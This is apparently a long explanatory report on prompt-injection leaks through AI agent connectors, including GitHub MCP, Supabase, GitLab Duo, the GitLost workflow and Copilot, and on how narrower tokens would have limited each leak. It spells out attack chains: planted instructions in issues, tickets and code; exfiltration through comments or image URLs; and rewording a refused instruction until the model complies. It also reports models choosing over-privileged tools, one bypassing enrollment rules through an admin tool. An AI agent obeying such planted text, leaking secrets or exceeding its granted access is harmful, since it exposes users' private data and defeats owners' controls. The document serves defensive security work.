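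Supabase has since added a check to the connector. According to the company, the server can ask the user to confirm SQL that would destroy data, but this doesn't guarantee human review because some applications can be set to answer automatically. The check probably would not have helped against the support ticket, since that attack only read a table and added one message.

The advice also rules out the task in the demonstration. To show a developer the latest open ticket, the agent has to read live data, because a development copy with invented customers doesn't contain real tickets. Protecting the keys then depends on limiting the agent's access to the tickets.

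## Has the same leak been shown in other connectors and with newer models?

Researchers have found the weakness shown in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations in a code assistant, several other connectors and agents that run unattended, and they were still finding it in 2026.

### GitLab Duo and the image that carried code

GitLab hosts code much as GitHub does, and its built-in AI assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* came out on 22 May 2025, four days before Invariant Labs' post about GitHub. Duo isn't an MCP connector, but it also works with the permissions of the person using it, so it can open any private project that person can.

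The researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) in a public project. When the victim asked Duo an ordinary question about that file, Duo followed the hidden instructions. It fetched code changes from a private iOS project the victim was working on and wrote them into the address of an image in its answer. The victim's browser tried to load the image, and that request sent the code to the researchers' server.

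Instructions hidden in descriptions, comments and commit messages (the notes developers attach to their changes) also worked. Legit Security says the same method could extract confidential issues, such as reports of unfixed security flaws, although its main demonstration took only code.

The researchers had told GitLab on 12 February. GitLab accepted both the prompt injection and the image display as security problems, and changed Duo to stop showing images or forms from outside GitLab's own domain. Legit Security writes that GitLab fixed both problems, but the patch it describes closes only the outgoing channel. Willison had observed that vendors usually respond this way. This was reasonable here because hardly anyone needs a code assistant to display pictures from unknown servers. GitHub's connector can't give up pull requests so easily, since opening them is one of its main uses.

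### Hosting, databases, support desks and web pages

By July 2025, a company called Tramlines had published exploits for the official connectors of Heroku, which hosts web applications, and Neon, which hosts databases. A commenter from Tramlines described the Neon exploit as similar to the Supabase one.

The Heroku connector uses an authorization token that the user saves in a settings file. Socket, a software security company, reproduces the connector's list of tools, which includes one that lists all the user's applications and another that transfers an application to a different owner. A hijacked agent that could use the transfer tool wouldn't have to copy data into a comment, because it could give the attacker the whole application.

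Neon warns that its connector can make accidental or unauthorized changes. It tells users to review every action the model requests, and recommends the connector only for local development. Supabase gives much the same advice, and both companies' advice has the same drawback for people who build directly on their live database.

Cato CTRL, a threat research team, used a support ticket to attack the connector from Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work and customer requests. According to Willison's summary of the demonstration, the attack took the same route as the one on Supabase, with the agent using the internal access of the employee who handled the ticket. Atlassian had promised that the connector would keep data secure and within permissions. The agent did stay within permissions, but they were the employee's, which were far broader than those of the outsider who wrote the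 ticket.

Pluto Security reported a related problem in the official connector from Apify, a service that extracts data from websites. A malicious web page could make the assistant contact the attacker's server through the victim's Apify account and expose data from the conversation. Users can't easily avoid untrusted content, because they install the connector to read web pages that strangers wrote.

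### GitLost

The most detailed case from 2026 involves another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released in February as a technical preview. It combines an AI agent with GitHub Actions, a system for running jobs when something happens in a repository. A team writes instructions in plain language, and the agent carries them out whenever the chosen event occurs. No person approves each step, so there are no dialogs like the ones that could have stopped the Pacman attack.

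GitHub had anticipated planted instructions and described its agents as running in isolated sandboxes with scoped permissions and control over network access (GitHub, 2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that GitHub's security guidance recommends least privilege, limiting the agent's direct access to secrets, and using separate jobs for privileged writes.

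Levi, in *GitLost*, a post of 6 July 2026 for the company Noma Security, describes a workflow with read access to the organization's other repositories, both public and private. It could also post comments. The attack had five steps:

1. Someone opens an issue in a public repository called `poc`. It reads like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting, and one of its requests concerns a README in another repository.
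2. An automation assigns the issue to someone, which starts the workflow.
3. The agent reads the issue's title and body.
4. The agent fetches the README of `poc` and the README of a private repository called `testlocal`.
5. The agent posts the contents as a comment on the public issue, where anyone can read them.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) mentions a third repository that the researchers targeted, but it was public and had no README. So the only private data leaked was one README from a test repository that Noma owned. The leak was this small partly by the researchers' choice, since the workflow's read access wasn't limited to READMEs.

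The credential was the workflow's own token. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, which shares its title with Levi's post, this token went to GitHub's MCP server, the same connector as in the Pacman attack, but here set to read-only. That setting didn't prevent the leak because the workflow had a separate tool for posting comments.

The attack depended on the agent's configuration. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organization with this setup and wait. According to Expert Insights, Noma named two conditions: broad permissions that included reading other repositories, and the ability to comment publicly. Public commenting is ordinary for a workflow that answers issues. The broad read access made the theft possible, because an agent that could read only `poc` would have had nothing private to publish.

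Some teams have a reason to grant the wider access, because a bug reported in one repository may come from code in another, and an agent that can read both will give a better answer. Nobody has published a count of the organizations exposed by combining this access with public issues. The trigger matters less. Noma's workflow started when an issue was assigned, but Levi says tests with other triggers also worked.

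The leak also depended on the model, which refused the planted instruction at first and complied only after the researchers tried variations. Expert Insights concludes that GitLost was due less to missing defenses than to a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that attackers could get around by rewording their instructions. This is fairer than headlines that blamed only GitHub, though GitHub did build the safeguard and offer the permissions.

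Noma told GitHub before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub knew about the publication. GitHub made no public reply at the time. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the company did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation.

Noma's proposal supports the view that configuration was central, since a warning about shared keys would be an odd remedy for a flaw in GitHub's code. It also makes GitHub's silence harder to defend, because the company could have published a warning without accepting that its product had a vulnerability, and the warning would have helped teams that set up such workflows. Noma sells access controls for agents and gains from the label "critical vulnerability".

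### When the credential itself escapes

In all these cases the agent misused a token that stayed with the product, but in two sets of findings from 2026 the attacker obtained the credential itself.

Security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the first set in April under the name "Comment and Control". They tested three agents that run on GitHub Actions, and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that all three leaked credentials.

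| Agent | Where the planted text was | Where the credentials came out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request | Rated it critical, at 9.4 on a scale that ends at 10 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue thread | A public comment on the issue | Paid $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | A change pushed to the repository | Called it a known limitation of the architecture, then paid $500 |

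The first two agents leaked the keys used to bill their model use, and the Claude agent also leaked a GitHub token. GitHub had built three layers of protection around Copilot, but all three failed, and Copilot leaked four credentials, including a GitHub token. The first two attacks required no action by the victim, because opening a pull request or an issue can start such an agent automatically. The Copilot attack required an unsuspecting user to assign the issue to Copilot.

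The other finding, RoguePilot, came from Orca Security in February. According to the security news site The Hacker News, it affected Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. When a user opened a Codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. An attacker could plant text there that made Copilot send the repository's token to an outside server, then use the token to take over the repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw.

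Microsoft (2026) found that text from an outsider could make another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, expose credentials. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May, six days after the report. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security reported a series of leaks in the default setup of an Anthropic repository. Anthropic fixed each one, and he then recovered secrets by another path.

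### Have newer models ended the problem?

The 2026 cases suggest that models partly resist injected instructions. In GitLost, the model rejected the plain instruction but accepted a reworded one. Microsoft's researchers also expected Claude to refuse a direct request to reveal a credential, and they had to disguise theirs. In the Supabase demonstration, by contrast, the planted message directly told the agent to read the secret table and post its contents.

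As with the Pacman attack, a published success doesn't show how often the leak would happen. Levi mentions repeated testing with variations but gives no count. Researchers publish the attempt that works, so the same blog post can describe a model that fails once in a thousand attempts or one that fails every second time.

A success rate answers the question better, provided it is reported with the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for three invented models.

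| Success rate for one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row corresponds to the products that Willison dismissed for claiming to catch 95% of attacks. The second would look close to a solution in a single-attempt test, but an attacker who could open a hundred issues would probably get through.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Repeating the same text may add little if the model nearly always responds the same way. An attacker who learns from each refusal, roughly as Noma did, will do better than the formula predicts.

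The victim may not see the failed attempts either. Microsoft points out that a public repository's workflow files are also public. An attacker can copy the setup, practice on the copy and then post one issue to the real target. Limiting how many issues a stranger may open would do little to stop this. Success on the copy doesn't guarantee success on the target, though, because the copy lacks the victim's private data and the vendor may change the model before the attack.

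A single-attempt rate from a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence of how often a patient attacker would succeed. Even a rate measured over many attempts applies only to the setting tested. A model that resists instructions in web pages may still follow them in a GitHub issue, where people are supposed to make requests.

Better models also can't fix every weakness behind these leaks. Meged argues that in the leaks he found, prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and the weaknesses were in the software around the model. That software approved an action at one stage and published its output at a later one without checking again. A model that rarely follows planted instructions makes such leaks rarer, but when it does follow them, the software will still publish the result.

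### Demonstrations and real thefts

None of the leaks described so far is a confirmed theft from a real victim. Invariant Labs, General Analysis and Noma staged theirs. Two months after Noma disclosed GitLost, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there was no confirmed report of its use against a real organization. The article appeared on a small news site, so it is weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

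People are attempting prompt injection outside published demonstrations. Microsoft began its research after noticing attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. In one attempt, an issue contained instructions that the model could see but readers of the page couldn't.

Another attempt got further, in a repository with a bot that could search its files, read them and open pull requests. Someone submitted a supposed feature request, and the bot opened a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had accepted it, the code could have stolen visitors' session tokens, the strings that keep them logged in.

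But the repository was a fork, a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the actor was using it to test which texts work "before disclosing or exploiting them". The actor may have been another researcher. The goal also differed from that of the connector leaks, since the bot was meant to plant code rather than publish private data.

Analysts at the security company Forcepoint reported in April 2026 that they had found ten such planted texts on the open web, and took this as proof that attackers are actively using the technique. The texts prove that someone intended to attack, but a theft also requires an agent with the right access to read the text and follow its instructions.

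Several confirmed leaks look similar but are of a different kind. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported a leak that affected more than 300 organizations and included billing records. The agents had access to private data and a way to send it out, since they posted the images to public repositories. Markovic attributes the leak to the agents, not to an outsider's instructions. Because such a leak needs no attacker, an agent's access would remain a concern even if someone solved prompt injection.

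In two other cases, attackers stole data by getting victims to install malicious software. VPNCentral's *GitHub Says Internal Repositories Were Breached After Poisoned VS Code Extension Attack* reports that attackers stole GitHub's internal repositories after compromising an employee's device through a code editor extension. GitHub confirmed the theft, but the figure of about 4,000 repositories comes from the group that claimed responsibility. Zealynx describes a malicious copy of the connector for Postmark, an email service, which appeared in September 2025. Agents that used it worked normally, but the connector secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email they sent through it.

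Incident databases don't always separate demonstrations from attacks that harmed people. *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is about a demonstration by researchers, but its AI-generated explanation classifies it as an incident in which the harm was "realized, not just potential". Anyone who counts such entries as attacks will overestimate the number of victims.

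The lack of confirmed thefts is more informative for channels that leave public evidence. If an agent posts stolen files in a public comment, anyone can find them, and Microsoft could notice attempts because they were in public repositories. When data leaves through an image URL or a reply on a private support ticket, the evidence is mostly in the victim's own logs, and the victim has to know to look for it.

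## What tokens can these connectors be given, and which do they get?

Someone who connects an agent to GitHub or Supabase today can choose among several credentials and settings, which range from letting the agent change every project the user can open to letting it read only part of one project.

### GitHub's tokens and its sign-in

GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token, classic and fine-grained. Neither allows more than the user's own account does.

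Classic tokens use scopes, and the most important one for an agent is `repo`. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines it as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. The user can instead pick `public_repo`, which gives similar access to public repositories only, or no scope, which allows only reading public information. No scope allows reading private code without also allowing changes to it. The user also can't restrict a classic token to certain repositories. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that it can access all the user's personal repositories and all those they can access in their organizations. So anyone who wants an agent to read one private repository with a classic token has to give it write access to all of them.

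A fine-grained token covers the repositories of one owner, a person or an organization, and the user can narrow it to selected ones. The user also sets each permission separately, so an agent might read the code in a repository but write only to its issues. Every fine-grained token can still read all public repositories on GitHub, so narrowing the token doesn't keep strangers' text away from the agent.

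The third option is to sign in through OAuth to GitHub's hosted version of the connector. GitHub (2025) recommended this for most users when it released a preview of that version, partly because it "avoids overprivileged tokens". GitHub says the credentials are short-lived and renew automatically, so users don't have to keep a long-lived token in a settings file.

It is less clear whether the sign-in also narrows the agent's access. GitHub (2026) lists 12 scopes that the connector's tools may need, starting with `repo`. Even some read-only tools need `repo`, such as the one that fetches the logs of automated jobs. The AI application must register with GitHub as either an OAuth app, which uses these scopes, or a GitHub App, which uses fine-grained permissions. Two people who sign in from different editors may therefore give their agents different access without noticing.

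| Credential | Repositories | Access | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token with `repo` | All that the user can access | Read and write | Until a date the user may set |
| Classic token with `public_repo` | Public ones | Read and write, as far as the account allows | Until a date the user may set |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen ones from one owner, plus reading all public ones | Chosen permissions | Until a chosen date, or unlimited |
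| OAuth sign-in | Depends on how the application registered | The scopes or permissions the user approves | Short, with automatic renewal |

### Supabase's tokens and settings

Until August 2026, a Supabase personal access token could do anything its owner's account could do, in every organization and project. In September 2025, Harmer said Supabase was planning narrower tokens, and on 10 August 2026 the company began offering scoped tokens to a small group of users (Supabase, 2026). These didn't work with the connector at first, so Supabase told anyone who needed a token for the connector to create a full-access one.

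Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each connector tool requires, and tokens created on the company's website are now scoped by default. The user chooses the organizations, projects and permissions, and Supabase's API rejects requests outside them. None of the permissions is limited to particular tables, so a token that allows database queries in a project covers both the table of support messages and the table of keys.

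The connector has settings of its own, which the user adds to its web address:

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Project scoping | Limits the connector to one project and removes the tools for managing the account |
| Read-only mode | Runs SQL as a read-only Postgres user and disables the other tools that change things |
| Feature groups | Chooses which groups of tools the connector offers, such as database or storage tools |

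To let an agent read one table but not another, such as the support tickets but not the keys, a developer needs a restricted Postgres role. Supabase's *Feature Preview* describes a way to give team members temporary access to a database under a chosen role, for anything from a few minutes to 90 days. The feature is off by default, and the official connector has no setting for it, so an agent would have to reach the database by another route.

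The service role key is at the other extreme. Developers can give it to a connector they build themselves, and an agent might also get it through one of the new permissions, which allows reading a project's API key secrets. These normally include the service role key. Supabase classes this permission as read-only, but anyone who reads the key can use it to change the whole database. Linking a project with Supabase's command-line tool requires this permission, so even a token made for ordinary setup may allow more than it appears to.

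### Hiding a tool or refusing the call

Some of these limits remove a tool from the list the connector sends to the model. Others make the service refuse a call that the token doesn't allow. The two are easy to confuse, and GitHub's connector uses both. In January 2026, GitHub introduced scope filtering, which works differently for each type of credential:

- With a classic token, the connector looks up the token's scopes when it starts and hides any tool that needs a scope the token lacks.
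- With a fine-grained token, the connector shows the model every tool, and GitHub's API refuses the calls that the token doesn't permit.
- With an OAuth sign-in, the connector can ask the user for another scope when a call needs it.

Comparing the lists of tools could mislead a user into thinking the fine-grained token is more powerful. With a fine-grained token that can only read one repository, the model still sees the tool for opening pull requests, but calls to it fail. With a classic `repo` token, the model sees the same tool, and it works in every repository the user can change. GitHub presents the filtering as a way to reduce clutter and prevent errors. Hiding tools adds no protection, because the API would refuse those calls anyway.

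Users can also hide tools themselves by naming the ones they want. GitHub recommends this to people who need only two tools, such as those for reading files and pull requests, because the groups those tools belong to contain 27 in total. The token may well still permit everything the user has hidden, so the setting limits an agent only if it can't reach GitHub except through the connector. Many coding agents can also run commands on the user's computer, and the connector's instructions suggest storing the token there in an environment variable or a file. An agent that finds the token can send its own request to GitHub's API, which checks the token but not the connector's settings.

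Supabase's read-only mode combines the two kinds of limit. The connector runs queries as a read-only database user, so the database rejects any write. The tools for deploying code or pausing a project are unavailable. Project scoping and feature groups are settings in the connector, so they don't narrow a token that the agent can also use elsewhere.

A service can enforce a token's permissions only on requests that use the token. Some of Supabase's database commands connect with the database password instead, so the token's permissions don't limit them.

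### Why are broad tokens common?

Setup instructions often steer users toward wide access. As of June 2026, GitHub's instructions for the connector advise users to grant only necessary permissions, but the first scope listed under "Minimum scopes" is `repo`. Supabase recommends both project scoping and read-only mode. The basic example in its instructions includes neither, though the address that users copy from its website has both filled in. Logging in to Supabase's command-line tool through the browser still creates a token with the account's full access.

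Narrow tokens take more work to set up. The creator of a fine-grained GitHub token has to choose an owner, the repositories and the permissions, and an organization may also require an administrator's approval. Until the token is approved, it can read only public resources. Some jobs are impossible with such a token, including contributing to a public project the user isn't a member of and working across several organizations at once, which open-source contributors and contractors often do. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps, but for now some careful users still have to use classic tokens.

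Mistakes in scoping also push users toward broader tokens. When a token is too narrow, the agent fails in the middle of a task, and the user notices and widens the token. A token that is too broad causes no such failure, so nothing prompts the user to narrow it.

The usual setup makes this worse because one saved token serves every task. An agent might fix a bug on Monday and publish a release on Tuesday, so its token always has to allow both. GitHub recommends separate tokens for different projects, but it caps fine-grained tokens at 50 per user and suggests building a GitHub App beyond that. The threat taxonomy *MCP-38* (2026) describes connectors accumulating scopes in a similar way, requesting more as they gain features and keeping them after those features are gone. It gives no measurements, so this is plausible but unproven.

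Finally, a token created for a prototype can still work when real customers arrive. Many of Supabase's users build directly on their live databases, as Harmer acknowledged. A full-access Supabase token also covers projects that its owner creates later. Users have been able to set an expiry date since September 2025, but Supabase's *Dashboard Updates* (2025) shows that they could also choose a token that never expires. Even a token limited to one project can become over-scoped without anyone changing it, if real customer records replace the project's invented ones.

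### What have researchers measured?

No available study measures how many GitHub or Supabase connectors hold broad tokens. The best data are instead on whether a connector checks who is calling it.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each an MCP greeting, and 7,973 replied as working servers.

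| How the server checks its callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

These figures describe the token that a client presents to the connector, not how much access the connector's own token gives it to the service behind it. If a connector has no login but holds a powerful token for that service, a stranger can use that token without any prompt injection. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company's customer records system and let anyone query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

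OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure login either. The researchers could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they handled OAuth. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over an account.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples, since outsiders can more easily audit servers that let them in. Both studies leave out connectors that run on a developer's own computer with a saved token, as the researchers' connector did in the Pacman demonstration.

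There is less evidence on excess permissions. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources. These counts show what the code can do, but many of the applications may need those functions.

Closer comparisons come from outside MCP. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions held by 789 serverless applications (programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) with those their code required. It found that 47.7% held more than they needed. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions where 1,896 would have been enough. These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a single wildcard entry can grant every action a service offers, and the study counts each action separately.

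*OAuthHub* (2026) tested a filter that sits between a user's data and the applications that request it through OAuth. With Zoom, WellyBox and FormLimiter, the filter removed on average 96% of emails, 97% of calendar events and 44% of form responses. This suggests that the applications' scopes covered far more data than their features used. Neither study involved agents, but people who set up connectors are unlikely to choose permissions more carefully than professional developers.

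### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

When a token is broad, the model's choices determine how much of the access it grants the agent uses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested, with no attacker involved, whether models choose powerful tools when weaker ones would be enough.

The researchers wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, such as databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario gave the model a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone. The first call to any lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeded. The higher-privilege tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a higher-privilege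 tool within five turns while it still had a lower-privilege one left to try.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The stronger models mostly chose higher-privilege tools after errors from weaker ones. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. In one example, a smaller model had to enroll a student in a biology course. The enrollment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment rules, although retrying would have worked.

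General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests made two small models much better at refusing, but their rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. That makes sense, since enrolling a student is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse. Telling models to prefer the least powerful tool helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged choices worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. That is still more than one case in four, which is a good reason to have the service refuse such calls as well.

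The rates come from a simulation in which every weaker tool fails the first time, so they probably overstate how often agents do this when tools work normally. The reviewers also discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had less privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that real permission systems contain many such cases. For example, an agent could read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including writes to BigQuery, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither contains the other, so which one is narrower depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks.

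Xu built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services, had no single smallest set of permissions, compared with 3.2% of the tasks for Google's services.

Xu also had six frontier models choose permissions from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, a much better result than in the tool study, but choosing from a list is easier than staying with a tool that has just failed. In 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which include the number of operations allowed and the number of services reached. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

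## Would a narrower standing token have stopped each leak?

In the GitHub, Supabase and GitLost demonstrations, the agent's token gave access to far more than the task needed. The only published rerun with narrower tokens seems to be one vendor's replay of the Supabase attack. But the researchers described their steps in enough detail to work out where each narrower token would have blocked them. The results below are inferred from those steps, not tested, and they assume that the model always obeys the planted text.

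### What a leak through one connector requires

An outsider can steal data through a single connector when three things come together in one conversation:

- a source the attacker can write to, such as a public issue;
- a secret the token can read;
- a place the token can write that the attacker can read, such as a comment on that issue.

This is Willison's trifecta, limited to what one connector supplies. The untrusted text can come from the same place the agent writes to, as with the Supabase ticket and the GitLost issue.

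Narrowing a token does little to keep an agent from reading text an attacker wrote. Every fine-grained GitHub token can read all public repositories, and an agent that helps with support tickets has to read what customers write. A narrower token can therefore stop a leak only by blocking the agent's access to the private data or by removing its ability to write anywhere the attacker can see.

Only a token that cannot read the secret keeps it out of the conversation. If the token can read the secret but not publish it, a hijacked agent can still fetch the data and leak it through another channel, such as a web-page tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about when agents leak, but the proofs have to assume that showing the user a reply has no effect an attacker can see. Dongol's example of such an effect is loading an image.

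A leak counts as stopped here if the service would deny the agent access to the secret, however the attacker reworded the planted text. It counts as reduced if the agent would get less of the secret, or would get it but couldn't publish it through the connector. It counts as unchanged if the published attack would still have worked in full.

### One public repository and nine private ones

Suppose a user has one public GitHub repository and nine private ones. An outsider opens an issue in the public repository asking for the READMEs of all the user's repositories, as Invariant Labs did in its test. The user then tells the agent to deal with the open issues.

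| Token | Private repositories the agent can read | Private repositories it can publish from through GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Full account, read and write | 9 | 9 |
| Full account, read-only | 9 | 0 |
| The public repository alone, read and write | 0 | 0 |
| The public repository and one private one, read and write | 1 | 1 |
| The nine private repositories, read and write | 9 | 0 |

The full-account token, a classic token with the `repo` scope, reproduces the original attack. Such a token lets an agent use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). Summarizing one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools.

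With the read-only version, the agent collects all nine READMEs and then fails when it tries to change the game's repository. Nothing appears in public, but the private text is still in the conversation, and another connector could leak it from there. The user would need a fine-grained token, since classic tokens have no such read-only option.

The token limited to the public repository does best. With it, the search for the author's other repositories returns only public ones, so even the names of the private projects stay private. Parkinson and colleagues agree that a fine-grained token with read access to that one repository "would have prevented the attack", though they didn't test it either.

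Adding one private repository to the token brings the leak back on a smaller scale. Going from nine private repositories to one is a large improvement if all nine are equally sensitive, but it helps very little if the remaining one holds the user's notes on salary and a planned move abroad. The agent can also read everything in that repository, so an attacker could use a different issue to request its code as well as its README.

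Although the last token covers nine repositories and the one above it covers two, the last token doesn't let the agent publish anything. The agent can still read the outsider's issue and all the private files, but it can't write in the game's repository. The token isn't safe, because a hijacked agent could damage all nine private projects. For theft through GitHub, though, which repositories a token combines matters more than how many it covers.

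### The Supabase settings, one at a time

**Project scoping** would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because the support messages and the secret keys were in the same project. It would have limited an attacker who also wanted data from other projects. Supabase says that without this setting, the connector can access every project in the organization.

**Read-only mode** would probably still have let the first planted query read the keys. That depends on whether the mode's database user bypasses row-level security, as the connector's usual role did, and Supabase's own warning suggests that it does. Harmer writes that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" in this mode, and gives the example of planted text that makes the model output users' personal data. The second query, which adds the keys to the ticket, would have failed, so the attacker would not have seen them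 there. The keys would still have been in the developer's conversation and in any logs the editor kept.

**Feature groups** can't stop this attack without also stopping the task. The database group contains `execute_sql`, a tool that runs whatever SQL the model gives it. The agent needed this tool to read the ticket, steal the keys and publish them, so turning off the other groups doesn't affect the attack. Feature groups control which tools the agent has, so they can't block one table and allow another when the agent reads both with the same tool.

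**A database role confined to the support tables** would have stopped the theft of the keys. Such a role can read tickets and messages and add a message, but it has no rights to `integration_tokens`, so Postgres would have rejected the hijacked agent's query for the keys, whichever tool sent it. The agent could still have read other customers' messages, since its task involves reading tickets. The developer wouldn't have had to design this role, because the support staff's `support` role in the demonstration already had roughly these rights, but the connector didn't use it.

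The developer also couldn't have set the official connector to use it, because the connector has no setting for choosing a role. Supabase now publishes a second connector for an application's own users. It is built on PostgREST, software that offers a Postgres database over the web and applies the database's own permissions. An agent signed in through this connector as a support worker should get the support worker's access. Supabase's new scoped tokens wouldn't help, since they don't distinguish between tables.

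Tansive has come closest to testing any of this, and its defense blocked the replayed attack. The result agrees with the reasoning above, but the test covered only one attack, and the person who ran it sells the defense.

### GitLost and the repository that triggered the workflow

An agent limited to `poc`, the public repository with the planted issue, would have had nothing private to publish. This limit is close to the default GitHub documents, under which a workflow's agent can read the repository it runs in and all public ones, but can read other private repositories only if someone adds a credential to the workflow. If the default was the same when Levi ran the tests, someone had added such a credential to give the workflow access to `testlocal`, the private repository. That would fit Noma's proposal for a warning about sharing keys between repositories.

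The default has also become easier to keep. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that workflows can use a token built into GitHub Actions, so teams don't have to create and store a long-lived personal one. A team that wants its agent to read a second private repository still has to add a credential, and whoever creates it again decides how much it can access.

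Such a team can keep the broad token and restrict the agent with a setting called `allowed-repos`. Without it, the agent can read everything the token can. The value `current` allows only the repository where the workflow runs, which would have stopped GitLost. The value `myorg/*` allows every repository under one owner. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* uses this pattern as its example of how to prevent unnecessary reads, but it would not have stopped the leak, because `poc` and `testlocal` belonged to the same organization. A team that copied the example could reasonably believe it had narrowed the agent's access and still be just as exposed to an attack like this one.

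GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the setting applies to both GitHub's connector and its command-line tool. The setting can only narrow what the token allows. It presumably doesn't cover files that the workflow copied into the agent's working folder beforehand. Workflows can copy those files with a separate token, so an agent could have access to both a private library and an outsider's text even when `allowed-repos` is set to `current`.

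A read-only token would have made no difference to GitLost, because GitHub handles writing from these workflows separately from reading.

GitHub also filters what the agent reads. According to its documentation, workflows in public repositories automatically hide content from the agent if it falls below a minimum level of trust. Levi's issue did reach the agent, so this default either came later or didn't catch it.

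### Where the boundary has to lie

The table puts the three replays together. The first column describes the kind of restriction, since each service has its own name for it.

| Token design | GitHub (Pacman) | Supabase | GitLost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to a group that still holds both the attacker's text and a secret | **Reduced** with one public and one private repository: the agent publishes from one private repository instead of nine | **Unchanged** with project scoping: both tables are in the project | **Unchanged** with read access to the whole organization: both repositories belong to it |
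| Read-only | **Reduced**: the agent reads all nine private repositories but can't open a pull request | **Reduced**: the keys enter the conversation, but the agent can't add them to the ticket | **Unchanged**: the connector was already read-only, and a separate tool posted the comment |
| Same token, fewer tools | **Reduced** if only reading tools remain and the agent can't use the token any other way | **Unchanged**: one tool reads the ticket, reads the keys and writes the reply | **Reduced** without the comment tool, but the workflow then can't answer issues |
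| Limited to the place the task is about | **Stopped** with the public repository alone: GitHub refuses to return private files | **Stopped** for the keys with a role confined to the support tables: Postgres refuses the query | **Stopped** with the triggering repository alone: the private README is out of reach |

The designs that stopped the leaks all **kept the token from reaching both the secret and the attacker's text.** Limiting a token to one project, organization or account rarely does this, because people create those units to keep track of ownership, billing or products. A product normally contains both its customers' messages and its own keys, and a company's public and private repositories sit in the same organization. Such a limit can greatly reduce what the token can reach and still leave it access to everything the attacker needs.

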